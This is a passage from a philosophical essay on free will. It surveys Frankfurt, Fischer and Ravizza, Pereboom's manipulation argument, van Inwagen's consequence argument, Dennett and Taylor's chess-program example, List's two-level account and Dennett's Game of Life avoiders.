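Dennett's definition refers to what the controller wants, but people often want incompatible things. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt had proposed a way to tell which desire a person identifies with. People have first-order desires, such as a desire for a drink, and second-order desires about which first-order desires to have. Frankfurt called the desire that actually moves someone to act her will. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. She has free will if she can have the will she wants. A creature with no second-order volitions is a "wanton", which doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and that Frankfurt had not explained why they should have any special authority.

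John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza looked instead at the process that leads to an action, which they called its mechanism. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, contrasts the guidance control they defended with regulative control, which requires real access to alternatives. A learner in a driving-school car with dual controls can have guidance control without regulative control. If she turns right, she is steering the car, even if the instructor would have made it turn right anyway.

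An agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, spell out what "moderately reasons-responsive" means, and Fischer explains ownership:

- Receptivity: there are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to act differently, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
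- Reactivity: in at least one such situation, the agent also acts differently for that reason.
- Ownership: the agent has taken responsibility for the mechanism. In the course of growing up, she has come to believe that her choices affect the world and that she is a fair target for reactions such as praise and blame.

Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50 but would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. If she would not have recognized the same at $6 million, her grasp of reasons would be too erratic for responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza therefore required a pattern of receptivity. This condition is stricter than the one in the first approximation, which they set out to refine in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book. They required much less for reactivity because they thought that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient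 reason could react to any.

In Todd and Tognazzini's counterexample, a man called Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he is unable to see that yours is. If his pattern of recognition is understandable despite this gap, he has guidance control when he slaps you, although he could not see what was wrong with it. If the gap stops the pattern from being understandable, he lacks guidance control even when he slaps someone else, Jessica, although he knows why he shouldn't. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the agent must at least be able to recognise the reason that actually exists. This seems right, and would require only a modest change to the account.

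### An addict, a phobic and a hypnotised man

Frankfurt developed his account by comparing unwilling and willing addicts. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, and when he takes the drug anyway, he doesn't act of his own free will. A willing addict is glad to have his craving. Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will isn't free, since the craving would move him whether he liked it or not, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

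By Dennett's definition, the unwilling addict similarly lacks control of himself, because he can't drive himself into the state he wants. The drug doesn't control him either, since it has no wants. Dennett would also ask what the addict can do over a longer period. Someone who can't refuse the drug tonight may still be able to book himself into a clinic tomorrow. For Fischer and Ravizza, guidance control depends on whether the process behind the drug-taking could respond to a reason to stop. If the craving is literally irresistible, the addict lacks this control even if he welcomes the craving. That may be the better answer for the willing addict, whose approval makes no difference to what he does.

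People with phobias usually recognise reasons well but have trouble acting on them. Alfred Mele described an agoraphobic who won't leave his house even for his daughter's wedding but would run outside if the house caught fire. Because he would react to one sufficient reason, Fischer and Ravizza seem to have to say that he has guidance control when he stays at home. They can answer that the fire would set off a different mechanism, but then they need a principled way of telling mechanisms apart. Todd and Tognazzini note that Fischer has since argued that the theory could do without the claim that reactivity to one reason is reactivity to all. Frankfurt gets the case right if the man hates his fear, but has to treat him like the willing addict if he has made his peace with it. On Dennett's account, control comes in degrees, so the man has little control over whether he walks out of the front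 door and perhaps more over whether he begins treatment.

Hypnosis raises a different problem. Imagine a hypnotist with much more power than real ones have. She plants a suggestion, and an hour later it makes her subject open a window, though he thinks he is doing it because the room is stuffy. On Dennett's definition, the hypnotist controls him if she could just as easily have made him close the window. Fischer and Ravizza can say that the mechanism isn't his own, since he never took responsibility for acting on planted suggestions. Frankfurt has more difficulty, because the subject passes his test if the hypnotist also gave him a second-order volition to be moved by the desire to open the window. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result because he thought it didn't matter how people had come to identify with their desires.

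### The manipulation argument

Derk Pereboom, a free will sceptic, designed a series of cases in which a man called Plum meets all the usual compatibilist conditions while someone else arranges what he decides. Plum kills White for selfish reasons. In every case his desire to kill White agrees with his second-order desires, his reasoning responds to reasons, and the desire isn't irresistible. He is often selfish, but he sometimes restrains himself for moral reasons.

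- Case 1: Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill him. He would not have done so if they had left him alone.
- Case 2: The neuroscientists acted only at the beginning of Plum's life. They programmed him to reason in a way that is often egoistic, and this leads by deterministic steps to the murder.
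- Case 3: There are no neuroscientists. Plum's community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist or alter the training.
- Case 4: Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature lead to the same reasoning and the same murder.

Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, thinks that Plum doesn't deserve blame in Case 1 and reports that many people agree. He challenges compatibilists to find a relevant difference between any case and the next that would make Plum responsible in one and not the other. If there is none, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and Case 4 is ordinary life if determinism is true. Pereboom argues that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does. He agrees with Dennett that people could shape and control their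 actions in robust ways even if determinism were true, but denies that this is enough for them to deserve blame.

Some compatibilists accept the challenge and reason from Case 4 back to Case 1. Michael McKenna argues that it isn't obvious that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 4, and that if the cases are alike, we should doubt our first reaction to Case 1. This is consistent, but it means holding a man responsible for a murder that somebody else caused him to commit by pressing a button.

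Others look for a difference between the cases, and according to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer finds one between Case 1 and Case 2. In his view, the mechanism isn't Plum's own in Case 1, where the neuroscientists intervene directly, but in Case 2 they only design him at the start. He can then grow up and take responsibility for the way he reasons, so he can be responsible even though someone intended the result.

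Dennett's reply points to the difference between Case 4 and the others. Sam Harris had compared a determined person to a puppet and earlier causes to the puppeteer. Dennett answered that a puppeteer is an agent, who may read our minds and secretly work against us, while the rest of our surroundings do nothing of the kind. He wrote that when sunlight reflected from a ripe apple leads him to pick it, he is using information from the world to control himself, and is not the puppet of a "Captain Worldaroundme". We have good reason to fear hidden controllers, but on this view it is a mistake to extend that fear to causes in general.

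Dennett also distrusted thought experiments in which neurosurgeons install mental states, because they leave out so much of what that would involve. As Fischer (2003) pointed out in a review of *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett's own stories about evolving organisms are simplified too. A general complaint about science fiction therefore can't settle the dispute over Plum.

Pereboom has a more direct answer to Dennett. He replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into being by chance, or with a force field, that has the same effect on Plum's brain. This removes the hidden controller, yet Plum may seem no more blameworthy than before. Dennett could reply that if Plum's abilities are intact, then what happened to him is closer to a bad mood than to manipulation, and bad moods rarely excuse murder. But this random event is unlike an ordinary bad mood, because it makes the difference between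 killing and not killing.

In 2017 Deery and Nahmias proposed a principled way to distinguish manipulators from ordinary causes. They used the interventionist theory of causation, which counts something as a cause if altering it would change the effect. Some causes are more reliable than others, as William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings illustrates. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it and never reach the magnet, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs over it to Juliet. For Deery and Nahmias, the causal source of an action is the cause on which it most reliably depends. They judge this by whether altering the cause would systematically alter the action, and whether the cause would still produce the action in different circumstances.

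Their example, adapted from one of Mele's, is a goddess called Diana, who designs a zygote so that the man it becomes, Manny, will one day steal a wallet. If she had foreseen different circumstances, she would have designed the zygote differently so that he still stole it. The theft therefore depends more reliably on Diana's decision than on anything in Manny. Danny also steals a wallet, in a deterministic world without Diana. No event before his birth is as reliable a cause of his theft as Diana's decision is of Manny's, because with slightly different surroundings the same event would not have led to it. The most reliable cause is Danny's own wanting and reasoning, so he is the source of what he does. In Case 1 and Case 2, the source is the neuroscientists' intention, just as Diana's decision is the source of Manny's theft. Case 3 is less clear, since a community can rarely guarantee how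 a child will turn out.

Deery and Nahmias apply the same test to the force field. It has no aim and would not have compensated for a change in circumstances, so Plum is again the source of the murder. His responsibility can therefore depend on whether somebody intended what happened in his brain, even though everything within him is the same. Experiments by Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo, among others, suggest that most people make roughly this distinction, holding a manipulator much more responsible for an action she meant to bring about than for one she caused unintentionally. These experiments are evidence about how people judge, but they leave open whether people should judge that way. The two tests of reliability might also conflict, in which case Deery and Nahmias would need a way to rank them.

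Still, their reply is the strongest of those that look for a difference, because it explains why intentions matter. It also covers the engineer who plans a whole flight in advance, which Dennett's appeal to feedback does not. But it makes self-control depend partly on things outside a person. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias later added that the argument assumes a manipulator who can predict perfectly, and that determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone could.

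### What control explains about choosing

Plum would notice nothing odd in Case 1. He would think about White, find his selfish reasons convincing and feel that he had made up his own mind. So feeling in control doesn't rule out a hidden manipulator, but the feeling may still be reliable in ordinary life.

At its simplest, control explains the difference between acting and being pushed. You can stop your arm halfway when you lift it yourself, but not when someone else lifts it. People with alien hand syndrome have a hand that does things they didn't intend. Dennett thought that an intention with no discernible cause would similarly feel like an intruder, whereas one that comes from your view of what is best is a model of freedom. Libertarians can agree, since most think that reasons influence free choices without determining them.

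The control account also makes sense of effort and self-restraint. Mill's reviewer thought that the struggle against temptation shows the will to be something more than the strongest desire. On a control account, we should expect this struggle when a person steers towards one thing while habit or appetite pulls her towards another. If the parent's thumb starts moving towards green and she stops it, she feels the correction as effort. Dennett's own example was grading essays, which he hated but ground through when the grades were due the next day. He wrote that if he could almost never do such things, he would begin to doubt his own free will. People can check this part of the experience whether or not determinism is true, because someone who resolves to keep a promise finds out whether she keeps it.

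Harris objected that we don't choose the brain events that lead to our choices, and so, as conscious witnesses, we don't control them. Dennett replied by comparing a choice to returning a serve in tennis. Once the ball is on its way, a player can't influence the unconscious processes that select a lob or a backhand, but she influenced them earlier by practising. Similarly, what a person decides or reminds herself of now can affect what she chooses later. If he is right, we shouldn't expect to find control by examining the moment of decision.

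This account also fits the reports of Wells's subjects, who felt more in control when they could tell which liquid they wanted. If control means driving oneself into the state one wants, then someone who doesn't yet know what she wants doesn't know which state to aim for.

Controlling oneself is different from sensing that more than one option is open. A thermostat can turn the boiler on or off, but we have no reason to think that either option feels open to it. Luther, who said that he could "do no other", may have had excellent control of himself while only one course seemed possible to him. Fischer and Ravizza deliberately leave alternatives out of their account of control, so the learner in the dual-control car can steer it without being able to make it go any other way. Degrees of freedom come closer to capturing the sense of open options because they concern the many things a person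 can do, but they describe her abilities across many occasions, whereas the parent feels that she can press either button on this particular occasion.

Fischer made this argument against Dennett in his review. When we think of several paths as open to us, he wrote, we picture them branching off from our actual past, with the laws of nature as they are. A benefit along a path matters to our deliberation only if we can "get there from here". Fischer found this picture hard to give up and thought it important that determinism apparently rules it out. Dennett thought that nobody had given us a reason to care about possibility in so narrow a sense. Both men thought that people could be morally responsible without this kind of openness.

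## What it means to have been able to do otherwise

Fischer's picture of paths branching off from a fixed past underlies the best-known argument that determinism leaves people only one option. Peter van Inwagen stated it in 1983 and called it the consequence argument. If determinism is true, whatever the parent does with her phone is a consequence of the remote past and the laws of nature. What happened before she was born isn't up to her, and neither are the laws. So their consequences, including her pressing red, aren't up to her either.

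Van Inwagen does not make the fatalist's mistake. A fatalist has to claim that the past and the laws are necessary, whereas van Inwagen claims only that nobody has a choice about them. Let Np mean that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true. If P₀ is the state of the world before there were any people, L the laws, and P the fact that she presses red, the argument goes like this:

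1. □[P₀ → (L → P)]. This is determinism, slightly rearranged.
2. N[P₀ → (L → P)]. Nobody has a choice about what is necessary.
3. NP₀. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
4. N(L → P). This follows from 2 and 3 by a rule called Beta.
5. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
6. NP. This follows from 4 and 5 by Beta again.

Beta lets us infer Nq from Np and N(p → q). It looks safe. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether everyone will die if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether everyone will die.

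In 1996, however, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose the parent leaves a coin in her pocket all day. She has no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, because she couldn't have made it land heads. The same goes for tails. Beta, together with the rule used in line 2, then implies that she has no choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails. But she does have a choice about that, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by redefining N. Fischer thinks the argument keeps its force even without a rule like Beta.

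Other compatibilists reject a premise. Some deny that the past is fixed in the relevant sense, and hold that the parent can do something such that, if she did it, the past would have been different. Fischer calls this picture of multiple pasts "as unintuitive as it is unlovely". Others deny that the laws are fixed. On a view inspired by Hume, laws only summarise everything that ever happens, including what people do, so they aren't settled until the end of time. Fischer finds it bizarre that he might help to write the laws of nature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, van Inwagen assumed only that the laws limit what people can do and don't depend on what scientists happen to know.

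David Lewis gave a more modest answer in 1981. He thought that if she had pressed green, a small departure from our laws of nature would have occurred shortly beforehand. She is able to press green, but this doesn't give her the power to break a law, because pressing green would neither be the departure nor cause it.

The argument also depends on what "up to her" means. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that "she could have acted differently" means "she would have acted differently if she had chosen to". On that reading, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. She would have pressed a different button if she had chosen to, even though no choice of hers would have changed the past or the laws of nature. Van Inwagen would reply that this is the wrong reading of "could", and much of the later debate concerns whether compatibilists can find a better one.

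### Black and Jones

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility doesn't depend on being able to do otherwise. Matheson (2017), in *Alternative Possibilities, Volitional Necessities, and Character Setting*, gives a version of Frankfurt's example in which Black wants Jones to kill Walter. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain, which he will use only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against the killing. Jones kills Walter for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems as much to blame as he would be if Black had not been involved.

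Black's plan depends on a sign of what Jones will decide, and this creates a problem for the example. If Jones's earlier state guarantees his decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist need not agree that Jones is to blame. If it doesn't, Jones might still decide to spare Walter before Black can act. Philosophers have devised new cases to avoid this problem, but Matheson thinks the best of them are now so complicated that it's unclear whether readers react to them as they did to Frankfurt's.

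Jones presumably feels that he could spare Walter. He is wrong because of the chip, whether or not determinism is true. So even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility, a person's sense of having several options may be false on a particular occasion without the person noticing.

### "I can do no other"

In *Elbow Room*, Dennett reached a similar conclusion using an example in which no one is waiting to intervene. Luther is supposed to have told the Emperor Charles V that he could do no other, in defence of his challenge to the Pope's authority. Dennett thought that even if this was literally true, and Luther's conscience left him only one course, we would not excuse him, because he was taking full responsibility for what he did.

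Luther is an odd example for a defender of free will to use. Malik (2011), in *A Book in Progress Part 9 Martin Luther's Accidental Revolution*, points out that Luther may never have spoken the words, that he thought the concept of free will blasphemous, and that he meant he was compelled. Dennett's argument can survive these points because it depends on how we judge Luther, not on his theology.

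Such cases are not rare. Dennett said that he could not torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, and he did not think this made him any less free. He admitted that he probably would do it if space pirates threatened to destroy the world otherwise, but that would be a different situation.

Dennett described such actions as unthinkable. Matheson prefers Frankfurt's later term "volitional necessity", because people with intrusive thoughts can think about things they would never do. Unlike the unwilling addict, someone who acts from volitional necessity wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. As Matheson sets out Dennett's argument, people are responsible for what they do from volitional necessity, and they would not be if responsibility required alternatives. So responsibility doesn't require alternatives, and if responsibility requires free will, there must be free actions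 without alternatives.

Matheson distinguishes the ability to do something from the power to do it, which requires both the ability and an opportunity to use it. Luther had the ability to keep quiet, since he would have done so if he had not objected to the Church's extravagance. He lacked the power because his conscience left him no opportunity. This stretches the word "opportunity", as nothing outside Luther prevented him from keeping quiet, but the distinction is useful because libertarians want the power to act differently in exactly the same situation, not just the ability.

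One reply is to deny that Luther lacked this power. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, suggests that Luther need not have meant that recanting was strictly impossible. On this reading, he could have recanted, but only by sacrificing his integrity, which people sometimes do.

Van Inwagen and Robert Kane instead accept that Luther had no alternatives when he spoke, and look for alternatives earlier in his life. In that case, Kane holds, Luther is accountable for speaking out only if he was responsible for becoming someone who had to. If undetermined choices formed his character, he is responsible for what that character later made inevitable.

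Matheson objects that we don't know whether Luther ever made such a choice, and that most people would probably still hold him responsible if they learned that he had not. He also doubts that undetermined choices form character reliably enough. In Kane's example, a businesswoman on her way to a meeting sees an assault in an alley and has to decide whether to stop and help. Kane thinks her decision helps make her more altruistic or more hard-hearted. But Matheson imagines that she decides to help, is mugged because the assault was a trap, and becomes so hard-hearted that she never helps anyone again.

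This shows that one choice doesn't guarantee a particular character, but Kane doesn't need it to. Someone who practises the piano for years deserves credit for her playing even though an injury might have ended it. Matheson's other example, a novel about a psychiatrist who lets dice make his decisions until his character dissolves, seems less relevant, because the businesswoman chooses for reasons she cares about. Matheson's doubt about Luther's past is harder to answer, because we praise and blame people every day without investigating whether any of their earlier choices were undetermined.

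Dennett went further and argued that nobody could ever find out whether a person could have done otherwise in exactly the same state. To test whether Luther could have recanted, we would have to return him to that state, down to the last particle, and see whether he ever did. Asking him again would not work, because he would remember the first time. Dennett thought we usually ask whether someone could have done otherwise because we want to know what to expect of them, and we learn that from how they behave in similar situations.

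Libertarians can answer that their view is about what is true, whether or not anyone can find it out. But van Inwagen himself allows that a person sometimes thinks her decision is still open when she is really discovering what she wants. Matheson describes this process as phenomenologically similar to an undetermined decision. If so, she can't tell from the feeling which of the two she is going through, and looking inside, as Campbell instructs, would not settle whether his own choices were undetermined.

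Still, someone who accepts all of this has learned only that she doesn't need the power to choose differently in exactly the same state. The parent seems to have two options, while Luther said he had only one.

### Austin's missed putt

Dennett later argued that people in a deterministic world can do otherwise. He and Christopher Taylor made this case in 2002 and revised it in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Taylor and Dennett 2010). They start from the ordinary idea that something is possible if it happens in at least one possible world, meaning a complete way things might have gone. Their simplest model of such a world is a function that assigns 1 to every point of space and time where there is matter and 0 to every other point.

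Most claims about what is possible concern only some of these worlds. If X is the set that matters, then "Austin could have holed the putt" means that in at least one world in X, someone who counts as Austin holes it:

◇ₓ(Austin holes the putt)

Whether Austin could have holed the putt then depends on which possible worlds are in X. If X is too large, it will include worlds in which Austin has had years of lessons and become a champion, and even a hopeless golfer will count as able to have holed the putt. So X should contain only worlds very like the actual one. Austin said he was talking about conditions "as they precisely were", so he seems to want X to contain only worlds that match ours exactly up to the moment of the putt. If determinism is true, the only such world with our laws is the actual one, in which he misses.

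Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to make X so small. They also note that Austin wrote that "further experiments may confirm" his belief that he could have holed the putt. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010) explains why this is awkward for Austin. Any further putt happens under slightly different conditions, on grass he has already walked over, so it could hardly confirm a claim about the exact original conditions. If he sinks nine of the next ten, he has shown that he can make similar putts.

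This shows that Austin was inconsistent, but it doesn't prove that he meant the broader claim. People often believe more than their evidence can establish, and he may have taken his success on later putts as evidence about the one he missed. About a quarter of the people Nahmias and colleagues asked about such a putt sided with Austin.

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett claimed that no serious investigator of possibility ever asks whether the same thing would happen in exactly the same circumstances. Fischer's explanation is that scientists don't know every detail of the past, so they ask only what is consistent with the laws of nature. It doesn't follow from this limit on their knowledge that what is possible given the exact past as well as the laws is unimportant to freedom.

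Anyone who wants X to be small faces a further difficulty. Suppose two worlds match exactly until the parent decides, and she then presses red in one and green in the other. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that nothing in her personality or psychology can explain the difference, because those were the same in both worlds. It is then hard to see why the difference should matter to her responsibility. Kane can answer that, in a case like the businesswoman's, each choice expresses reasons that are her own. That explains why either choice would make sense, but not why she makes one rather than the other.

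### Could the losing program have castled?

Taylor and Dennett's main illustration is a computer on which two deterministic chess programs play each other repeatedly. To get a random number, perhaps for choosing between moves it scores equally, a program uses a pseudo-random generator, whose digits look random but come from a fixed calculation. The games therefore vary, but if someone switches the computer off and restarts it, the programs play exactly the same series of games again.

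Suppose a chess program loses a game it would have saved by castling, which moves the king and rook together to bring the king to safety. Castling was legal in that position. Could the program have castled?

Each time we restart the computer and wait for that game to come round, the program will again fail to castle. The same is true of every other move it didn't make, so its programmer learns nothing from the replay about how well it plays. She will learn more by giving it similar positions, or the same position with a different random number. She may find that it castles in most of them and that in the lost game its search happened to stop one step too early. Or she may find an error in the code that prevents it from ever castling on that side. We would naturally say that the program could have castled in the first case but not in the second. The two cases differ in the program's competence,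 even though determinism holds in both.

A reader of the Philosophical Disquisitions post objected that saying the program could have castled with a different random number is like saying the golfer could have made the shot if the grass had been at a different angle. The blogger agreed that the same game would always come out the same way, but thought this irrelevant because Taylor and Dennett were asking which facts about possibility bear on practical and moral life.

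Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* objects that a computer with a source of true quantum randomness would not repeat its games after a restart. This is correct, and Taylor and Dennett mention that a Geiger counter could supply such randomness. But the randomness would not make the program play better. If it castled because the counter happened to click, we would have no more reason to credit it with the move than if a pseudo-random digit had caused it. Taylor and Dennett conclude that indeterminism adds no worthwhile possibilities or competences.

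The chess program example gives compatibilists a clear, useful sense of "could have" that is consistent with determinism. An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still object that no one thinks the program has free will.

### Abilities as dispositions

Moore's analysis, on which people can do whatever they would do if they chose to, is too broad. List imagines someone whose obsession makes her psychologically incapable of trying to do anything else. It may still be true that she would succeed if she tried, so Moore's analysis implies that she can do otherwise even though she cannot try to.

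In the early 2000s several philosophers proposed treating abilities as dispositions, like the solubility of sugar. A sugar lump is soluble even when it is dry, and a glass is fragile even when it is packed so well that it would survive a fall. For Michael Smith, whether someone could have resisted a temptation depends on what she does across a range of similar situations, not only on what she did in this one. Kadri Vihvelin holds that free will is a bundle of dispositions, including the abilities to deliberate and to decide for reasons, and that people have them because of their intrinsic make-up. Michael Fara defines the ability to do something, roughly, as the disposition to do it when one tries in suitable circumstances.

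Vihvelin's account handles the obsessive better than Moore's, since someone who can't respond to any reason for trying lacks one of the abilities in her bundle. It also offers a new answer to Frankfurt. Black's chip would stop Jones from using his ability to spare Walter, but it doesn't remove that ability, just as packing a glass doesn't remove its fragility. The account also explains why determinism might be harmless. The parent has a working thumb, understands both buttons and responds to reasons, so she keeps the ability to press green even if the past and the laws of nature guarantee that she won't do so this time.

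The usual objection to dispositional accounts is that having a general ability isn't the same as being able to use it now. List describes a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes in an audition. She still has the general ability, and in that sense she "can" play the sonata. But she can do little to play it any better during the audition, and it would be harsh to blame her. The philosopher Ann Whittle, whom List quotes, concludes that dispositional accounts capture only a global sense of ability, which is not enough for moral responsibility.

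A defender can reply by appealing to a more specific disposition. The pianist is disposed to play well at home but not in front of a jury, so she lacks the ability that the audition calls for. The parent isn't frozen, and she would press green if she came to think the meeting more urgent. This seems right, but the defender then has to say how specific the relevant ability should be. If determinism is true, the parent doesn't have the ability to press green in exactly the state she is in. Taylor and Dennett faced the same problem when they had to decide how large X should be.

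### List's two levels

Christian List thinks we can say where to stop. In *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will*, he told Nautilus that he had found Dennett's books very persuasive but had begun to notice "little gaps or instances of imprecision". One was the choice of X, which he thinks might strike readers as somewhat ad hoc. List also thinks that free will requires more than a disposition, because more than one action must really be possible for the agent at the time.

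Determinism, strictly speaking, is a claim about physics, that the complete physical state of the world allows only one future. To conclude that only one action is possible for the parent, we must also assume that whatever is physically impossible in that state is impossible for her as an agent. List denies this. He argues that we should determine what an agent can do by describing her situation in the terms of our best theory of human agency, which includes beliefs, desires, intentions and visible surroundings but not the positions of particles.

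Two facts connect these descriptions. Her psychological state can't differ unless something physical differs, but many different physical states can realise the same psychological state. Here is a small model in which the physical states in each row follow one another by deterministic laws:

| Physical state as the phone buzzes | Next physical state | Psychological state as the phone buzzes | What she does |
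|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | Torn, remembering the promise | Presses red |
| b₁ | b₂ | Torn, remembering the promise | Presses green |
| c₁ | c₂ | Torn, remembering the promise | Presses red |
| d₁ | d₂ | Thinking only of the meeting | Presses green |

Each physical state has exactly one successor, so determinism holds. But a₁, b₁ and c₁ all realise the same psychological state, and that state can lead to her pressing either button. If we also assume that all three have the same psychological history, then both actions are possible for her in List's sense, even if she is in a₁ and will press red. When she thinks only of the meeting, only one action is possible for her in this model.

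Let h be the actual physical history of the world, and let σ be the function that assigns to each physical state the psychological state and visible surroundings it realises. An action is possible for the agent at time t if she performs it in some physically possible history h′ such that σ(h′) matches σ(h) at every moment up to t. List's definition gives Taylor and Dennett a principled choice of X, as the set of all histories that match the actual one in every respect used in a theory of agency.

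He supports this with a story from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued in the 1970s that "can" always means "can, in view of" something, which speakers usually leave unstated. We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. In Kratzer's story, a Professor Schielrecht declares it senseless for a judge to ask whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, because given the whole situation, including all the man's dispositions, he could not. But the judge meant only certain aspects of the situation, so the professor answered a different question.

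List argues, more ambitiously, that the possibilities are real. We believe in magnetic fields because our best physics refers to them. Our best explanations of human behaviour, such as those in decision theory and game theory, treat people as choosing from a set of options, and adding or removing an option can change what people are likely to do even if they never choose that option. List concludes that we should take those options as seriously as we take magnetic fields. He accepts that a deterministic theory of psychology would refute his argument, but thinks such a theory unlikely because genes, upbringing and similar factors usually account for only part of the variation in what people do. He has since applied his conditions for free will to AI systems, arguing that a system would have free will if explaining its behaviour required treating it as an agent that chooses among alternatives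 and controls its actions.

If the same psychological state can lead to either button, which one the parent presses looks like a fluke. List replies that an action can be possible for someone without being rational for her or endorsed by her. Luther could have recanted, but he endorsed only speaking out, so his choice was not arbitrary. This reply helps less when the parent is evenly torn, because then whether she presses red or green depends on a physical detail that she neither knows nor cares about. Libertarians face much the same difficulty when they say that an undetermined event settles the choice instead.

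Openness of this kind also exists where there is no freedom. The result of a roulette spin is open if we describe the wheel and the ball only roughly. List would say that the wheel isn't an agent, so its possibilities are not options for it, which is a fair answer. But an incompatibilist will ask why leaving out the physical details makes a person's options real when it only makes the wheel hard to predict. List's answer depends on his view that psychology describes facts of its own, and those who think only the physical facts settle what can happen will not accept it.

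### Which "could" do people feel?

Searle said that people sense they could be doing something else with all other conditions unchanged. Taken literally, this is the sense of "could" used in the consequence argument. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Free Will* describes what many incompatibilists want as the capacity to act otherwise "holding all the physical facts fixed". If the parent feels that she has this capacity, determinism implies that she is mistaken, and Dennett's remarks about Luther can only persuade her that she doesn't need it.

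Taylor and Dennett's sense allows small differences in conditions, so it replaces what Searle described. But it is close to what Mill reported and to what most of the 96 students said, that something would have had to be different. It also fits how people think in hindsight, since a golfer who is annoyed at himself for missing a short putt is often thinking that he makes putts like that.

The dispositional sense also replaces the felt one, and it fits the moment of choice less well. The parent has the ability to press green even while she is asleep, but she feels that she could press either button only when the phone buzzes and she has to decide. The disposition can help explain why the feeling is often right about what she is able to do, but not why she has it at that moment. One compatibilist suggestion is that she has it because she doesn't yet know what she will choose.

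List comes closest to "all other conditions remaining the same", because he holds fixed the promise, the dread of Liam's name, and everything else that she could notice about herself. He varies only the physical detail, which she does not experience. If her feeling is only that nothing in her thoughts or circumstances settles the matter, it can be accurate in a deterministic world. But if she feels that nothing at all settles it, List has changed the content of her experience to something that determinism allows.

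An experiment might help decide between these. Deery and colleagues taught their participants that, under determinism, Obama would choose Biden again if everything were the same. List can agree, since "everything" includes the state of every neuron. But on his account it might also be true that Obama, with exactly the same thoughts but a slightly different brain state, would have chosen someone else. Researchers could explain this to participants too, then ask whether it is enough to make their own sense of having two options correct.

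## Freedom and the limits of prediction

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett gave another argument that determinism threatens people less than they fear. He denied that everything in a deterministic world is inevitable. "Inevitable" means "unavoidable", he pointed out, and even if the past fixes everything that happens, there can be creatures that see harm coming and avoid it.

### Avoiders in the Game of Life

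Dennett's example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has no players. A grid of square cells, each either on or off, changes at every tick of a clock, and what a cell does next depends only on its own state and its eight neighbours. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, gives the rule as Dennett stated it:

- If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
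- If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next tick, whatever it was before.
- In every other case, the cell is off at the next tick.

Suppose three cells in a row are on and all the cells around them are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The cells at the ends have only one each, so they turn off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it turns back into a row. The rules involve no chance, so the starting pattern fixes every later one.

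Larger patterns are easier to describe without mentioning cells. A glider is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. A million-by-million grid has 2 to the power of a trillion possible starting patterns, so enthusiasts who want to build something that lasts can't rely on trial and error. They think about gliders and eaters instead, and look for parts that can block, dodge or survive incoming patterns. According to Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Conway was certain that living beings would arise on a large enough board and start squabbling over territory.

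Dennett's argument, slightly shortened, goes like this:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders, which avoid harms.
2. Whatever they avoid is avoidable, or "evitable".
3. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
4. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

An eater in Conway's Game of Life is a poor example of an avoider, since it can't predict that a glider is coming. Foresight takes something more like a "choice machine". Dennett borrowed the term from the AI theorist Gary Drescher and explained it in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason. A situation-action machine follows rules that specify what to do in each situation. A choice machine predicts the probable result of each of its options and picks one according to how much it values the result. Both kinds of machine can be deterministic.

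Dennett told Reason magazine that people have more freedom if determinism is true. Someone who has to cross a field in a thunderstorm can time her run to avoid the lightning if it follows a pattern, but not if it strikes at random. This is a good argument for wanting a world with reliable patterns, but a world with some randomness can have them too.

### The baseball that was never going to hit you

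Dennett has an imaginary critic called Conrad raise the obvious objection. Conrad says that real avoidance turns something that was going to happen into something that doesn't happen. He argues that if determinism is true, nobody ever does that, because whatever they avoid was never going to happen.

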